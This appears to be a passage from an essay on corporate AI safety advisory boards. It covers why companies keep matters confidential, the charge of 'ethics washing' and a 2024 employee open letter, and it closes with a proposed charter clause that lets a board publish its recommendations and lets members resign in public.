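Companies have legitimate reasons for resisting these rules. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors, and even Anthropic, which gives METR unusually wide access, withholds it. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to be sure outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property. A listed company also has to be careful about who learns of a product before its investors do.

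Appointments can also go wrong. If members of Google's 2019 council had served fixed terms and been removable only for cause, the company could not have met its employees' demand to remove Kay Coles James, since she had done nothing wrong as a member. A member may also turn out to be lazy or to have a hidden interest in a rival. Safety board members are unelected, unlike directors, who answer to shareholders and the courts.

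A safety board that publishes its objections can also put its company at a competitive disadvantage. If a rival laboratory has no board, the company with one gets the bad headlines even if the rival is more reckless, and the rival's executives may conclude that they were wise not to have a board. A law that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

These reasons support a short list of things the board must keep secret and a fair way to remove bad members. They are much weaker reasons to stop a board from revealing, once a product is public, that the company released it against the board's advice. Revealing this rarely gives a competitor anything useful. It embarrasses the company and may help people who sue it, but a board loses most of its influence if it can't embarrass the company.

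### Ethics washing

Some critics call advisory AI safety boards "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a polluter advertises its concern for the environment. They say a company appoints distinguished people, gives them no power, and uses their names to reassure customers and fend off regulation.

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, made a similar argument in an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient" to change this, as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI's directors, who had full legal power, had fired Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, and he returned within days.

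Defenders of weak boards argue that advice can improve decisions even when it isn't binding. Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras, and Microsoft says its internal committee led it to turn down sales. Axon's decision benefits people whom police cameras would have misidentified, whatever the company's motives for having a board.

A safety board can improve a company's conduct and still mislead the public about it. The company may take the board's suggestions on small matters and ignore them on the product that brings in most of its revenue. The small improvements are real, but they also make people more likely to believe that the company is careful about everything, so the board misleads the public more than one that achieved nothing would.

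Critics and defenders could therefore agree to judge a company by whether the public can find out when it overrules its board. If so, the company gets credit only for the advice it takes. Otherwise, even an excellent adviser may be helping to sell something she opposed. A company that consults its experts privately and never mentions them in its advertising is not ethics washing, because it isn't using them to win anyone's trust.

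### A model clause on publication and resignation

A board with little bargaining power should probably give up other demands before it gives up the right to speak. The following clause could go into a charter, and into each member's contract so that she can rely on it if the company sues her. The time periods in it are only suggestions.

1. The Board may publish any recommendation 14 days after sending it to the Company. Before publication, the Company may remove only trade secrets, personal data, legally privileged material and details that would help someone cause serious harm. The Board may say that the Company has removed something and whether this changes the meaning.
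2. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the Company will publish a reply that accepts or rejects it and gives reasons. If the Company accepts, it will name the date by which it will act. If it publishes no such reply in time, the Board may announce that the Company has rejected the recommendation.
3. A member may resign at any time and explain why in public. She must keep the secrets listed in paragraph 1, but she may always say that the Company rejected the Board's advice or failed to seek it. The Company will not ask any member to promise not to criticise it, and will not make any payment depend on her silence.
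4. If the Company closes the Board, the members may publish a final report within 90 days, including every recommendation that the Company has not carried out. The Company will pay the reasonable cost of the report.
5. If the Board and the Company disagree about a removal under paragraph 1, an arbitrator whom they chose when the Board was founded will decide within ten days. The Board may publish the rest of the text while it waits.
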